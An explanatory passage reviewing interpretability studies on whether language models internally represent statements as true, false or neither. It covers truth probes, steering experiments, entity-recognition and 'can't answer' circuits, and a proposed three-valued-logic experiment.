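A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To check for this, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad cut statements short, as in "The city of Riga is in", and shifted the activations forwards and backwards along the "true" direction. They measured how much more this changed the log-probability of the correct continuation, "Latvia", than that of a random one.

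| Probe that supplied the arrow | Normalized effect | Combinations of model and dataset with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way, all tokens | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |
| Two-way, with a separate arrow for negation | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| Three-way, last token only | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| Two-way, difference between averages | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |

The new probe clearly outperforms the simplest one, but its lead over the best two-way probe is well within the margin of error. The normalized effect is also unsigned, so a push towards "true" would still count if it made the right word *less* likely.

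More importantly, they steered only along the "true" arrow. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models use the "neither" signal for anything.

### Is this a three-valued logic?

*The Trilemma of Truth* recommends three-valued logic for probing, but it defines "neither" by a threshold rule. A statement is true for a model if the model's stored knowledge makes it probable enough, false if that knowledge makes its negation probable enough, and neither otherwise.

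This status isn't truth-functional, for the same reason as in the example of George's marital status. "Staakess is in Marbate or it isn't" has probability 1, so it is true even if neither half reaches the threshold.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad list the equation P(p) = 1 − P(not p) among the flawed assumptions of earlier probes. Their own definition is compatible with the equation, because a claim and its negation can both have a probability of 0.5 and miss the threshold. Their results are evidence against the idea that "neither" statements lie halfway along a line from false to true, where a two-way probe could recognize them.

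Their statements include negations but no "and" or "or", so they could test only the truth table for "not". The "neither" label stays the same when a statement is negated, as the table requires, but it would also stay the same if it reflected only the model's ignorance or the strange names in the statement. They leave conjunctions to future work. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) shows that such tests are feasible, since two-way probes trained on simple statements also worked on conjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B and, less well, on disjunctions.

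### What invented names measure

The statement about Staakess could stand out in a model's activations for at least three reasons:

- **It may have a gap.** There is no such city, so Strawson would presumably call the statement neither true nor false. (Russell would call it false.)
- **The model doesn't know whether it is true.** For all the model can tell, Staakess might be a real town that its training data never mentioned.
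- **The names are unfamiliar.** The model may react to the words "Staakess" and "Marbate" whatever the statement says about them.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intended the invented names as a stand-in for facts a model could not have learned, and they say this needs further checking. The transfer between subjects doesn't provide that check, because all three datasets use invented names.

Independent evidence indicates that models react to unfamiliar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) broke the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models into many separate signals. They found one signal for names that the model has learned facts about and another for names that it hasn't. The second responded to the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", but not to the real ones. The same two signals worked for basketball players, films, songs and cities.

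These signals also influence answers. Strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smallest model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar people and things, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Gemma 2 9B appears in both studies, so at least one of the 16 models contains a signal that a "neither" probe could have detected.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared invented names with fictional ones in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, a follow-up from the same group as *The Trilemma of Truth*. They counted "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" as neither true nor false, like the statement about Staakess, although models have probably read about Bikini Bottom. They put 100 statements of one kind before a question about a real city and checked whether 21 models still accepted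 true statements they had accepted before.

The median model stopped accepting just over half of those statements when statements about invented names preceded them. It stopped accepting 27% when the preceding statements were about fictional places, or 17% when those were true in their stories. Familiarity is the obvious explanation for the difference. The effect was much smaller inside the models. When Dies and colleagues retrained the probe with one kind of "neither" statement relabelled as true, its classification changed for fewer than 8% of the true statements in every dataset.

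### The "can't answer" circuit

Anthropic researchers have traced how recognizing a name can lead to an answer or a refusal. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, which sport Michael Batkin plays. It apologized and said that it had no record of him. Asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". They propose the following mechanism:

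1. Any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features by default. (A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can interpret.)
2. An unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin does nothing to stop them, and the model declines.
3. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress "can't answer", so the model answers.

When Lindsey and colleagues artificially strengthened the "known" features for Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess.

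The circuit controls whether the model answers. It responds to a question and a name before the model has formulated any claim that could have the value ½. It seems closer to Friedman's suspended judgement, which concerns a question, than to a truth value. The "can't answer" features activate both when the model lacks information and when it corrects a user's false premise, so they alone wouldn't be enough to determine which response it should give.

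Recognizing a name is also different from knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognized his name, and suppressing them strongly enough made it decline to answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues more generally that internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned about a subject, so errors based on learned associations produce much the same signals as correct answers.

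The circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues also say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Missing information and questions nobody can answer

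*Knowing When Not to Answer*, by Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, is the 2026 study that comes closest to separating ignorance from indeterminacy, and it avoids invented names. The researchers trained probes on six newer open models with three kinds of unanswerable question: mathematics problems with a missing quantity, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and questions that nobody can answer, such as whether we invented mathematics or discovered it.

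A probe's score is how often it ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one, so guessing would score 50%. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems scored 77–97% on another, and probes for passages scored 77–90%. But a probe trained on questions nobody can answer scored only 46–57% on one of the mathematics sets, though it was almost perfect on new questions of the kind it was trained on. This looks like evidence that models represent the two kinds of unanswerable question differently.

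Kamiński and colleagues then found that a classifier with no access to the model could identify the unanswerable questions from word frequencies alone, scoring 94%. When they removed from the activations whatever those frequencies could predict, the transfer to mathematics rose to 77–80% in three of the six models. Choosing another layer or rescaling the activations also weakened the separation in some models, so they call the question unresolved.

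Even a clean separation would not have shown that models recognize truth-value gaps, because the questions nobody can answer include predictions, unsolved problems, controversies and counterfactuals. An unsolved problem usually has an answer, while a prediction may lack a truth value and a controversy may be a disagreement over values.

### An experiment that could separate them

A better experiment would vary three things independently: whether a claim has a truth value, whether the model knows it, and whether the words are familiar. One way is to put "Mary has stopped smoking" after different background facts, with the rule that it counts as neither true nor false if she never smoked:

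| Background | Status of "Mary has stopped smoking" |
|---|---|
| Mary smoked until last year and hasn't smoked since. | True |
| Mary smoked last year and still smokes every day. | False |
| Mary smoked last year, and nobody has recorded her habits since. | True or false, but unknown |
| Mary has never smoked. | Neither |

Each background would also appear with an invented name in place of "Mary". If a "neither" probe responds to "Staakess has stopped smoking" after the first background, it is detecting strange names, because that background makes the sentence true.

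The words in the backgrounds could still reveal the answer, as "never" does here. Researchers would need to use many different wordings and check that a classifier based on word frequencies fails on the same items. They should also test the probe on other kinds of gaps, such as borderline cases of "tall", and on ordinary unknown facts, such as the birthdays of obscure real people. A probe that responded to the other gaps but not to the birthdays would be good evidence of a distinct internal status.

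Testing compound sentences would show whether that status follows truth tables. The next table gives the status each sentence should have. The entries in the last column are correct if every way of filling in the missing values makes exactly one of "has stopped" and "still smokes" true.

| Sentence | Smoked last year, unknown since | Never smoked, Ł3 or K3 | Never smoked, supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
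| Mary has stopped smoking. | Unknown | Neither | Neither |
| Mary has not stopped smoking. | Unknown | Neither | Neither |
| Mary has stopped smoking or given up smoking. | Unknown | Neither | Neither |
| Mary has stopped smoking or still smokes. | True | Neither | True |
| Mary has stopped smoking and still smokes. | False | Neither | False |

The two sentences with "or" matter most. If a model's internal status for unknown claims followed Łukasiewicz's tables, a probe would classify both as "unknown" when nobody has recorded Mary's recent habits. If the model tracks what is still possible, the probe should classify "has stopped smoking or still smokes" as true. Avoiding "not" in that sentence makes it harder for the model to succeed just by recognizing the pattern "p or not p".

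Researchers would also have to steer the model along each direction they found. Steering along the "unknown" direction should make the model more likely to say that it doesn't know whether Mary has stopped smoking, and steering along the "neither" direction should make it more likely to say that she never smoked.
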